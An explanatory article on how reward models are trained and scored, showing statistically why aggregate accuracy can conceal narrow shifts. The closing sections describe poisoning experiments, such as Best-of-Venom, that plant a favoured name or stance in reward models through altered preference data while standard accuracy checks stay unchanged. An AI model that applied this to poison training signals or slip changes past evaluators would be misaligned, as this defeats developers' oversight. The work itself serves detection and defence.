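# Why aggregate reward model accuracy conceals narrow shifts in what is rewarded

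## What a reward model does and how its accuracy is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which estimates how highly people would rate that answer. Developers use these numbers to train language models on tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a tactful letter of apology. A program can't check tact the way it can check a sum, but a reward model can estimate it, and can do so for hundreds of thousands of letters. Training a language model this way is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

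Developers judge a reward model mostly by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the better of two answers the higher score. Accuracy can stay about the same from one version to the next even when the reward for a single topic, phrase or opinion changes a lot.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, producing a preference pair. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) describes how developers usually train a reward model on these pairs. They copy an existing language model and replace its last layers, which predicted the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. They then train the copy on the preference pairs.

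The training rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that $A$ beats $B$ as

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

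Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. If $y^+$ is the answer the labeller chose and $y^-$ the other one, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) = \log\big(1 + e^{\,r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)}\big),$$

and training lowers the average of this quantity over all pairs.

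Suppose $A$ scores 1.8 and $B$ scores 0.8. The margin is 1, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers $A$ is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The loss is about 0.31 if the labeller chose $A$ and about 1.31 if the labeller chose $B$. The gradient with respect to the scores is also nearly three times as large when the labeller chose $B$, and it moves the scores in $B$'s favour instead of widening $A$'s lead. Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, because the formula uses only their difference. A score of 1.8 therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

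Developers then use the finished reward model to train a language model, called the policy, which is treated as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the mean score of the answers to the same prompt from each answer's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of those scores (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Rubric System*). Answers that score above the mean become more likely, and those below it become less likely.

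Most recipes add a KL penalty, a term that discourages the policy from moving far from its starting distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The whole objective is then to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts. There is also a way to use the scores without changing any weights. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases no person grades the answers along the way, so an error in the scores goes straight into the result.

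### Pairwise accuracy

Take $N$ preference pairs that the reward model did not see in training. Its pairwise accuracy is the share in which the labelled better answer scores higher:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,r(x_i, y_i^+) > r(x_i, y_i^-)\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 5. Random scores would satisfy the inequality 50% of the time. Headline accuracy is the share of comparisons that satisfy it, averaged over a whole benchmark or validation set.

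*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical paper on imperfect rewards, calls ranking accuracy the primary metric for reward models in RLHF. According to the paper, accuracy is popular because anyone can collect preference labels, while nobody has access to the true reward that the scores are supposed to approximate. Developers also use accuracy to choose which models to keep. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model over several rounds and in each round kept the checkpoint, or saved state of the network, with the highest accuracy on a set of human-verified pairs.

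### How the main benchmarks work

Developers used to test reward models mostly on held-out portions of older preference data. Lambert and colleagues report that accuracy on those sets tops out between 60 and 70% because the people who labelled them disagreed so often. Their benchmark, RewardBench, released in March 2024, instead uses pairs of answers where one is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug in the other.

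RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of answers in four sections. Chat (358 pairs) sets good answers against plainly weaker ones. Chat Hard (456) has trick questions, as well as answers that look polished but respond to a slightly different instruction. Safety (740) includes dangerous requests, where the reward model should score a refusal higher, and harmless requests that contain alarming words, where it should not. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code, and reference math solutions with faulty ones. The overall score averages the section scores with a score on older test sets, which gets half the weight of a section.

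RewardBench is now of little use for telling strong models apart. The top model in the 2024 paper, ArmoRM, scored 89.0; by July 2025, Liu and colleagues' main model scored 96.4. They also compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench did not reliably do better on newer benchmarks than those scoring around 80.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder in two ways. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that real users typed to chatbots, which reduces the chance that a reward model was trained on them. And in five of the six domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model is counted as correct only if it gives the right answer the highest score, so random scoring gives an accuracy of 25%. This is not strictly pairwise accuracy, but it still depends only on the order of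 the scores.

| Domain | Prompts | What sets a right answer apart | Score of the main Skywork-Reward-V2 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors, according to two language-model judges who must agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u", which a program checks | 66.2 |
| Math | 183 | Correct result, by majority vote and then a check by hand | 77.6 |
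| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that the other three answers comply with | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Stays on topic, where the wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several equally good answers | 81.2 |

The Ties domain is the only part of the benchmark where the size of the margin between scores matters. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should score all of them above every wrong one without strongly favouring green over red. Part of the Ties score therefore depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

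The headline number is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores. For the model in the table, that mean is 84.1, but weighting the domains by their number of prompts would give 88.7. Prompts in smaller domains count for more in the unweighted mean. Changing one result in precise instruction following moves the headline number by about 0.10 points, compared with about 0.03 for one in Focus.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two halves. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, drew one half from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. This half contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 models, with prompts in more than 121 languages. Accuracy on it is how often the reward model agrees with the voter, excluding ties.

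The other half of PPE tests reward models on correctness rather than human preference. It has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, each with 32 answers that one language model wrote and a program graded. Frick and colleagues mostly removed prompts where under 10% or over 90% of the answers were correct. For pairwise accuracy, they draw five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They also plot how good the reward model's pick is as the number of answers rises from 1 to 32, which can reveal a model that picks worse answers when it has more options. PPE reports 12 metrics in 12 domains. Another benchmark from the same month, *RM-Bench* (2024), adds versions of each answer in different styles.

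### Where the scores stand in 2026

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) still lists the Skywork model as the highest-scoring trained reward model on RewardBench 2, at 84.1. The model is fairly small, with 8 billion parameters, and was trained on 26 million preference pairs using only the Bradley–Terry loss. On PPE, it scores 77.3 for human preference and 83.4 for correctness. Liu and colleagues also released an experimental version whose training data included additional pairs they had discarded, with the labels reversed. That version scores 86.5 on RewardBench 2, and on PPE it scores 79.8 for human preference and 87.2 for correctness.

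The higher numbers of 2026 come from general-purpose language models acting as judges. Jia and colleagues reached 90.7 on RewardBench 2 with an unmodified open-weight model, Qwen3-235B. Their system has the judge list the differences between two answers, write criteria for those differences, and compare the answers on each criterion. Weng and colleagues combine criteria written in advance with an overall grade and some programmatic checks, and get 85.1. Jia and colleagues report PPE results only for the Chinese part of the human-preference data, so those results can't be compared with the Skywork figures above.

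Models can still improve on RewardBench 2, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page lists as not saturated, with results for 188 models. Old benchmarks also stay in use after newer versions appear. *BiArbiter* (November 2026), a paper on a multimodal scoring model, includes full breakdowns for both versions of RewardBench.

### What counts as a narrow shift

When a developer retrains a reward model and its overall accuracy stays the same, its scores may still change in some small region. A narrow shift is a change in reward confined to a few prompts, one attribute, or an attribute on certain prompts. An attribute is any describable feature that an answer has or lacks, such as a word, a format or a stance. A bonus is the extra reward an answer gets for having the attribute, other things equal.

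Let $r_0$ be the old version and $r_1$ the new one. Let $s(x)$ be 1 for the affected prompts and 0 for the rest, and let $a(y)$ be 1 if the answer has the attribute.

A shift on certain prompts has the form $r_1(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + s(x)\,d(x,y)$, where $d$ differs between answers to the same prompt. For example, on questions about tenancy law, answers that tell the user to check local rules might drop below answers that confidently state one country's rule as if it held everywhere, while scores on every other topic stay the same. *BiArbiter* describes a real, deliberate shift of this kind, in which a late "targeted repair" stage raised accuracy on RewardBench's harmless-but-alarming prompts by 6.8 points over an earlier checkpoint. On that subset of 250 prompts, this is 17 more wins, which would have raised headline accuracy by about 0.6 points if nothing else had changed. The shift was visible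 because the benchmark happens to contain the prompts it affected.

A uniform shift in how a reward model scores one attribute can be written as $r_1(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + b\,a(y)$, where $r_0$ is the original reward, $a(y)$ measures the attribute in answer $y$, and $b$ is the bonus. Suppose every answer that ends with an offer of further help gains 0.3, whatever the prompt. If two answers used to score the same and only one ends with an offer, the Bradley–Terry probability that it is preferred rises from 50% to 57%.

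A shift that rewards an attribute only on certain prompts combines the two conditions: $r_1(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + b\,s(x)\,a(y)$. For example, naming a particular laptop brand might add 0.3 to an answer's reward when the user asks what to buy, but add nothing in an essay on the history of computing. Someone could miss this shift by testing shopping prompts without looking at brands, or by averaging the effect of the brand name over all prompts.

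A routine change of training data or starting model can shift some kinds of reward and leave others alone, without any sabotage or mistake. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public preference collections and found that one collection helped more with Focus and Safety and the other with Factuality, while Math scores depended mostly on the starting language model.

A shift is a difference between two versions of a reward model, whereas a bias is a difference between one version and the human preferences it stands in for. If a reward model has given long answers too much credit since its first release, comparing the third version with the fourth won't reveal this bias, because the excess cancels out. A developer can find a shift by using the older version as a reference, but finding a bias requires an outside standard of what a good answer is. A shift can also be an improvement,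 as the *BiArbiter* repair was on the prompts it targeted.

### Why developers want to know before policy training

The most direct test would be to train a policy with the new reward model and see how it behaves. Frick and colleagues call this the gold standard but "prohibitively expensive", and they point out that the long wait for results slows down work on the reward model itself. Malik and colleagues tried best-of-n sampling with 113 reward models but full policy training with only 17, partly because they limited this training to reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy. Scoring a few thousand stored answers with two versions of a reward model takes much less compute than training a policy.

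Even setting aside the cost of training, it is hard to judge a reward model by the policy trained on it, because the policy's behaviour also depends on the training prompts, the strength of the KL penalty, the learning rate and the model it started from. Malik and colleagues found that some reward models with top benchmark scores produced poor policies when the reward model and the policy had different starting models. This happened even when the starting models were closely related, as with a reward model based on Llama Instruct and a policy based on Tulu, which were tuned separately from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Weakening the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not eliminate the problem. They conclude that good benchmark scores are necessary for RLHF but not sufficient. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also treats the link between accuracy and trained policies as an open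 question.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also notes that a reward model doesn't have to be perfectly accurate to produce a good policy. A good policy therefore doesn't prove that the rewards were right, and if a policy starts recommending a laptop brand, the developer has to work out whether the reward model or something in the training run caused it. Before policy training, the developer has only the reward model to examine and can test it directly on any prompt and answer.

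## Four ways an average hides a local change

Suppose a developer retrains a reward model, and the new version gives a bonus to answers that name Tavrell, a fictional maker of kitchen appliances, but only on shopping prompts such as "Which kettle should I buy?" The developer compares the two versions on a benchmark of 2,000 preference pairs, about the size of public benchmarks. Only 20 of the pairs, or 1%, have shopping prompts. The old version ranks 90% of all pairs correctly, including 18 of the 20 about shopping.

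For now, this example assumes that the benchmark is almost ideal for exposing the bonus. In at least 16 of the 20 shopping pairs, the worse answer names Tavrell and the better one doesn't. The new version gets only 2 of the 20 pairs right.

### Dilution

Headline accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy inside a slice and the accuracy everywhere else. If the slice has a share $w$ of the benchmark, the change in the headline is

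$$\Delta \mathrm{Acc} = w\,\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{slice}} + (1-w)\,\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{rest}}.$$

If accuracy doesn't change outside the slice, the second term is zero, and headline accuracy changes by $0.01 \times (-80) = -0.8$ points, from 90.0% to 89.2%. A slice that holds 1% of the pairs can't change headline accuracy by more than one point, even if its own accuracy falls from 100% to zero.

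On a benchmark that averages over domains, such as RewardBench 2, $w$ is the slice's weight in that average, not its share of the pairs.

Is 0.8 points a lot? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool, so that another draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary between draws, is

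$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Acc}\,(1-\mathrm{Acc})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{2000}} \approx 0.67 \text{ points}.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the old version's interval runs from 88.7% to 91.3%, and the new version's score is well inside it. A developer who has only the two headline scores has to account for the uncertainty in both, and the standard error of their difference is about 0.97 points. The score would have to drop by about 1.9 points to be distinguishable from sampling error, but a 1% slice can lower it by at most 1 point. A slice whose accuracy fell by 80 points would need to contain nearly 50 pairs to cause a detectable drop.

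Real benchmarks can be noisier than this formula implies, because it assumes that the questions are independent. Miller shows that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error triples once the calculation accounts for this grouping. The correctness half of PPE draws five pairs from each prompt, so the formula may also understate the noise there.

### Noise and offsetting gains

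The developer can do better than compare two headline scores, because both versions scored the same pairs. Pairs that both versions rank correctly, or both rank wrongly, carry no information about which version is more accurate. That leaves the losses, $L$, which the old version ranked correctly and the new one doesn't, and the gains, $G$, where the reverse holds. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar published a test that uses only these two counts:

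$$z = \frac{L - G}{\sqrt{L + G}}.$$

If the versions were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. The difference $L - G$ would then average zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{L+G}$, and $z$ would fall above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance about 5% of the time.

If the Tavrell bonus were the only thing that changed, there would be 16 losses and no gains, and $z$ would be 4. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of all 16 being losses would be 1 in 65,536. The developer would therefore know that something had gone wrong, even without having heard of Tavrell.

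But retraining also flips pairs that have nothing to do with kettles. Suppose it flips 60 other pairs from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right. These flips cancel in the overall accuracy, which is still 89.2%, but they all add to the denominator of McNemar's formula. With 76 losses and 60 gains, $z$ is $16/\sqrt{136}$, or about 1.4, and two equally accurate versions would differ by at least this much about 17% of the time. The shopping slice still has 16 losses and no gains, so the change is obvious to anyone who checks that slice.

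| Other pairs flipped in each direction | Losses | Gains | $z$ on the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 26 | 42 | 26 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 76 | 60 | 1.4 |
| 82 | 98 | 82 | 1.2 |

Only 26 flips each way, or 2.6% of the other pairs, are enough to bring $z$ under 1.96. The best evidence on how often such flips occur comes from language models answering test questions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared models with compressed copies of themselves, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. Accuracy mostly changed by 2 points or less, but 5% or more of the answers could flip between right and wrong, and in one case 13.6% did.

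Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same pattern in 1,707 published comparisons. In 145 of them, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. Across the 145, the median share of questions whose answers changed between right and wrong was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, on a subject with 198 questions, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and 17.17% from wrong to right. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 1, the weakest possible evidence of a difference, even though about a third of the answers had changed in this way. Singh notes that exact ties are more likely on such a small test.

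Some flips occur with no change to the model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran an 8-billion-parameter model twice with the same command and found that 1.3% of its results flipped. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Rounding error causes these flips because it can change how a long generated answer continues. It is less likely to affect a reward model that outputs one number, but retraining, unlike a rerun, changes the model's weights.

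Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the variance of the difference between two models on a question is usually close to $\mathrm{Acc}(1-\mathrm{Acc})$. For 90% accuracy and 2,000 preference pairs, this rule of thumb implies about 180 disagreements, as in the last row of the table. Two versions of one reward model are probably more alike than the typical pair in Wang's data, so 60 flips each way, or 120 disagreements, is plausible, though not measured.

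The assumption that gains and losses are equal in number is less obvious than it looks. Only 198 of the pairs outside the slice were wrong to begin with, so 60 gains means that 30% of them flipped, against 3.4% of the pairs that were right. This could happen if the wrongly ranked pairs were mostly close calls. Gains are also more likely because a preference pair has only two possible orders, so any change of order corrects a wrong result. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* points out that when a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, it has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

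One remedy is to report the losses separately. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on updating classifiers, defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. In the example, this rate is 3.8%, which shows far more change than the 0.8-point fall. But it would have been 3.0% without the Tavrell bonus, so the developer would need to know the usual rate to recognize 3.8% as suspicious.

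#### Noise between training runs

McNemar's test can show that one finished model ranks pairs less accurately than another, but not that the new training data caused the difference, because retraining on the old data would also have produced a slightly different model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured this effect while fine-tuning a language model by varying only the random seed, which sets some of the initial weights and the order of the training data. Scores moved by roughly twice the sampling error, which was plus or minus 3.4 points on 1,000 questions.

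Reward models trained on preference data vary less in accuracy. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.2 points. A new seed could therefore cause a fall of 0.8 points, so a developer who saw one would have little reason to investigate.

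#### Passing an equivalence test

Singh argues that developers shouldn't conclude that two versions are equivalent just because they found no significant difference, since a small enough test would never find one. An equivalence test instead requires the developer to show that any difference is acceptably small. The developer declares the largest acceptable difference in advance, then checks that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that limit. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh audited had declared a limit in advance.

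The Tavrell model would pass such a test. With 136 disagreements, the standard error of the paired difference is 0.58 points, so the 90% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −1.8 to +0.2. The whole interval is within 2 points of zero, the limit that Singh uses. The verdict would be correct, since overall accuracy has moved by less than 2 points. Errors on a 1% slice can't exceed the limit, because they can lower overall accuracy by at most 1 point.

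### Missing coverage

So far the benchmark has contained 16 or more shopping pairs in which only the worse answer names Tavrell, and a developer who didn't know about the bonus would be very lucky to have them. Using the notation for a bonus $b$ that applies to an attribute $a(y)$ on certain prompts $s(x)$, the new margin is the old margin plus a correction:

$$m_1 = m_0 + b\,s(x)\,\big[a(y^+) - a(y^-)\big].$$

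If neither answer names Tavrell, the bracket is zero. It is also zero if both do, because both scores rise by $b$ and the margin stays the same. A pair can reveal the bonus only if exactly one of its answers has the attribute.

If a fraction $q$ of answers name the brand, and the two answers in a pair are independent, the chance that exactly one names it is $2q(1-q)$. For $q = 5\%$ this is 9.5%, so about two of the 20 shopping pairs can show the bonus. The chance peaks at 50%, when half of all answers have the attribute, and then falls, so an attribute that 95% of answers have is as hard to test with random pairs as one that 5% have.

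Even those two pairs may not lower the score. If naming Tavrell is unrelated to quality, the brand will appear in the better answer about half the time, and the bonus will then widen a correct margin or even correct a wrong one. On average, that leaves one pair that could turn from right to wrong, which would lower headline accuracy by 0.05 points. There is also a 14% chance that none of the 20 pairs has the brand in exactly one answer.

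More generally, if a property occurs in a share $p$ of cases, the chance that $n$ randomly drawn cases include none is $(1-p)^n$:

| How common the property is | 250 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 20,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 13.5% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 81.9% | 13.5% |

About 1 in 1,000 pairs is a shopping pair with Tavrell in exactly one answer (1% times 9.5%). If the developer searches 2,000 random pairs and finds no example of some property, that property could still occur in up to 0.15% of pairs, at 95% confidence. Finding a single example wouldn't help much either, since one flipped pair could easily be noise.

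These odds matter because a reward model scores far more answers in training than in testing. A property that occurs once in 10,000 answers will probably be absent from a benchmark of 2,000 pairs, but will appear about 50 times in 500,000 answers generated by the policy. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a similar gap for finished language models, which can behave safely in a small beta test but give out dangerous information once they handle billions of requests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even tests on deployment-like conversations have limited power to measure sufficiently rare behaviour.

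A benchmark can be large enough to rank models but too small to capture rare properties. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models for computer-checked mathematical proofs, has 250 pairs. The paper justifies this size by showing that the ranking of models stabilizes at around 250 pairs. That is a sensible criterion for comparing models overall, but if a property occurs in one pair in 1,000, a random sample of 250 pairs has a more than three-quarters chance of missing it.

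The formula is also too optimistic, because nobody draws benchmark pairs at random from the answers that a particular policy will write. If Tavrell started selling kettles after the benchmark came out, $p$ is zero and more data from the same source won't help. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's prompts and answers differ substantially from those in policy training.

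*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* offers some evidence on the other side. It found that accuracy did not consistently predict the trained policy's quality better when the benchmark's answers came from the model to be trained. But the reward models in that experiment differed because the researchers had reversed random shares of their training labels, which should do damage across all kinds of answers. Almost any set of answers would show that damage, including sets that would miss a brand bonus because the brand never appears in them.

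### Accuracy keeps the sign of the margin and drops its size

Even if the benchmark contains a pair in which only the worse answer names Tavrell, the bonus changes accuracy only if the better answer previously led by less than $b$. More generally, Razin and colleagues write that accuracy depends on how a reward model ranks outputs, "disregarding the degree of separation between their rewards".

In one test pair about kettles, the better answer recommends a sound, inexpensive kettle and scores 2.10. The worse one recommends a recalled Tavrell kettle and scores 0.40, or 0.70 with a bonus of 0.3. It loses by a wide margin either way, so the pair counts as correct for both versions of the reward model. Benchmarks contain many pairs like this by design, because a clear difference in quality makes the label reliable.

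Now the policy answers the same prompt three times. All three answers are sound, and the old version of the reward model scores them 2.10, 2.05 and 1.90. The third names Tavrell, so the new version gives it 2.20, which moves it from last place to first. With best-of-n sampling, this is the answer the user would see. The bonus was too small to reverse the ranking of the test pair, but larger than the differences between these three answers.

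Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this situation is common. Their reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs, but two models from different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of the same 16 answers was best, both for summaries and for a helpful assistant. This held at every model size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. Such disagreement is partly harmless, since several of the answers may be equally good, but a bonus for a brand shifts all of those close choices toward that brand.

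A developer can recover some of the lost information by looking at the margins. In the recalled-kettle pair, the margin falls from 1.70 to 1.40, and the Bradley–Terry loss rises from 0.17 to 0.22. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) build a test that converts each margin into the probability that the reward model assigns to the better answer, which they call its confidence. They then alter the prompts or answers, for example by adding typos, and measure how the confidence changes on each pair. This paired test detects when a reward model still ranks the answers correctly but with what they call "dangerously low confidence", which a count of flips would miss. The same method would work for comparing two versions of a reward model on identical pairs.

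How well the average margin reveals a shift also depends on dilution and noise. Suppose all 20 shopping margins fall by 0.3 without changing sign, and retraining adds random changes with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every margin on the benchmark. Within the shopping slice, the average fall is 2.7 times its standard error ($0.3 / (0.5/\sqrt{20})$), which is fairly strong evidence of a shift that accuracy misses completely. Over all 2,000 pairs, the average fall is 0.003, only 0.27 times its standard error. Replacing accuracy with average margin or average loss would therefore not help a developer who looks only at the overall figure.

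The retraining noise could also be larger than 0.5. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models from the same base model and data, then compared their scores for identical answers. The variance ranged from 3 to 14, a standard deviation of about 1.7 to 3.7. Part of this probably comes from differences in the models' overall score levels, which cancel when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. But if the noise in the margins had a standard deviation of 2, the fall of 0.3 would be only 0.67 times its standard error, even within the slice.

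Differences in the size of margins also affect how fast a policy learns, through what Razin and colleagues call reward variance.

### When the headline does reveal a shift

A collapse in a large slice is easy to detect. If shopping prompts made up 10% of the benchmark, the same collapse would add 160 errors and lower headline accuracy by 8 points. McNemar's $z$ would be 9.6 even with the 60 unrelated flips in each direction.

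Broad damage is also easy to see, even when it is mild in any one place. If the new version lost one in 20 of the pairs that the old version ranked correctly, whatever the topic, there would be 90 extra losses and $z$ would be 6.2. Headline accuracy also has its best record of predicting policy quality when the damage is broad. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tested reward models with random label errors and reports a rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Even there, reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

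A change in a small slice can show up in overall accuracy if the developer compares the versions pair by pair and retraining has changed little else. This is most likely after a light update, such as a short round of extra training on a few new examples. In the Tavrell case, up to 25 unrelated flips in each direction would still leave $z$ above 1.96. More pairs also help, because for a given rate of flips the noise shrinks relative to the change. On about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues detected a fall of 0.29 points between two ways of running a 70-billion-parameter model, with 4.2% of results flipping. Repeated measurements can reduce the noise further. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, a difference between two models must usually reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 if the models also answer each problem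 many times. A reward model gives nearly the same score every time, so its developer would have to average over several training runs instead.

Kübler and colleagues also compared ways of combining results from several tasks. Pooling all the questions, as a headline score does, worked best when a model had become worse on every task. When it had become worse on just one, the most sensitive method was to calculate $z$ for each task and test whether the largest value was bigger than chance would explain. That method would detect the Tavrell bonus in the original 20 pairs, but only if shopping were a separate task.

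## Cases in which one preference moved and the usual checks stayed quiet

The Tavrell bonus is invented, but researchers have deliberately created a similar one. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on two public preference datasets after adding a small share of altered data, about 1% to one and under 5% to the other. The aim was to make the models favour answers that mention a chosen name in a chosen tone, such as answers that speak well of Coca Cola. The paper tested six names (Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell) in two tones on both datasets, for 24 combinations.

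The HH-RLHF dataset contains people's choices between two chatbot answers, and the Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) dataset contains preferences inferred from votes on Reddit. The table compares reward models trained with and without the altered data, with results averaged over the six names.

| How often the reward model scores... | HH-RLHF, original data | HH-RLHF, altered data | SHP, original data | SHP, altered data |
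|---|---|---|---|---|
| the labelled better answer above the worse one (ordinary accuracy) | 71.8% | 71.8% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| an answer with the name in the chosen tone above the labelled better answer | 22.2% | 87.8% | 64.7% | 89.8% |
| approval of the name above disapproval, where approval was the aim | 64.4% | 95.5% | 46.5% | 91.4% |
| disapproval above approval, where disapproval was the aim | 35.0% | 88.2% | 52.2% | 92.1% |

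Ordinary accuracy didn't fall. The SHP test set already has about 18,000 pairs, which brings the standard error down to 0.33 points, and it still showed no drop, so more pairs would not have helped. Most likely, the test pairs rarely cover the preference that moved, because they come from the original collections, where presumably few answers mention Pfizer or Shell. Baumgärtner and colleagues warn that a developer who looks only at the usual evaluation scores would struggle to notice the change.

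Meanwhile, the share of comparisons in which an answer with the name beat the answer labelled better rose from 22.2% to 87.8% on HH-RLHF. A language model wrote the answers that contain the name, so part of the rise may come from the reward model learning to reward that writing style rather than the name. A similar preference for style probably explains why the SHP model trained on the original data already preferred such answers 64.7% of the time, since they were competing with Reddit comments.

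The comparisons between tones have fewer confounds, because the same language model wrote both answers and both mention the name. On HH-RLHF, the original reward model scored the disapproving version higher only 35.0% of the time. The reward model trained on data altered to favour disapproval did so 88.2% of the time, a reversal that writing style can't explain.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained policies for three rounds on answers picked by best-of-n sampling, with 32 answers per prompt. In 18 of the 24 combinations, answers that used the name in the chosen tone became steadily more common and made up at least 10% of the top-ranked answers by the end. In ten of the twelve approving combinations, the name appeared with approval in answers to at least 95% of test prompts. Disapproval was harder to instil, and in five disapproving combinations the share ended at 3% or lower.

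These figures overstate the reward model's own effect, because the policies' initial fine-tuning also used altered data. When the researchers used an unaltered reward model to rank the same policies' answers, it rarely picked one containing the name unless most of the answers did. They conclude that changing the reward model alone would probably change a policy's behavior only for names that the policy already mentions fairly often.

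The models are also old and small by current standards, with 3 billion parameters for most of the reward models and 11 billion for the policies, and the experiment used only one training method. The shift was broader than the Tavrell bonus because it favoured the name on every kind of prompt. Some policies mentioned the name in almost every answer, relevant or not, so a developer who read a few dozen of those answers would have noticed.

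### Later experiments on altered labels

Accuracy does fall when the test set includes the kind of pairs whose labels were altered. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), reversing the labels on a targeted group of examples lowered the accuracy of two small reward models on the HH-RLHF test set, and accuracy was lowest when the whole group was reversed. Presumably the test set contained pairs of the targeted kind with their original labels, which the altered reward models ranked wrongly.

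*SAFER* (2025) reports a more mixed result. It reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the labels to damage a reward model's judgement of safety. At some of those levels, chat scores stayed comparable to the original model's, but reversing a different selection of labels noticeably damaged both safety and chat. A benchmark with a safety section, such as RewardBench, is much more likely to expose this kind of shift than a test of general chat. It would have no such advantage in exposing a shift in how the model scores mentions of Shell.

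Accuracy can also change little when the damage is broad. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, although 11% of the models' preferences flipped. If both figures describe the same test pairs, about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, a pattern of offsetting flips also seen in compressed language models.

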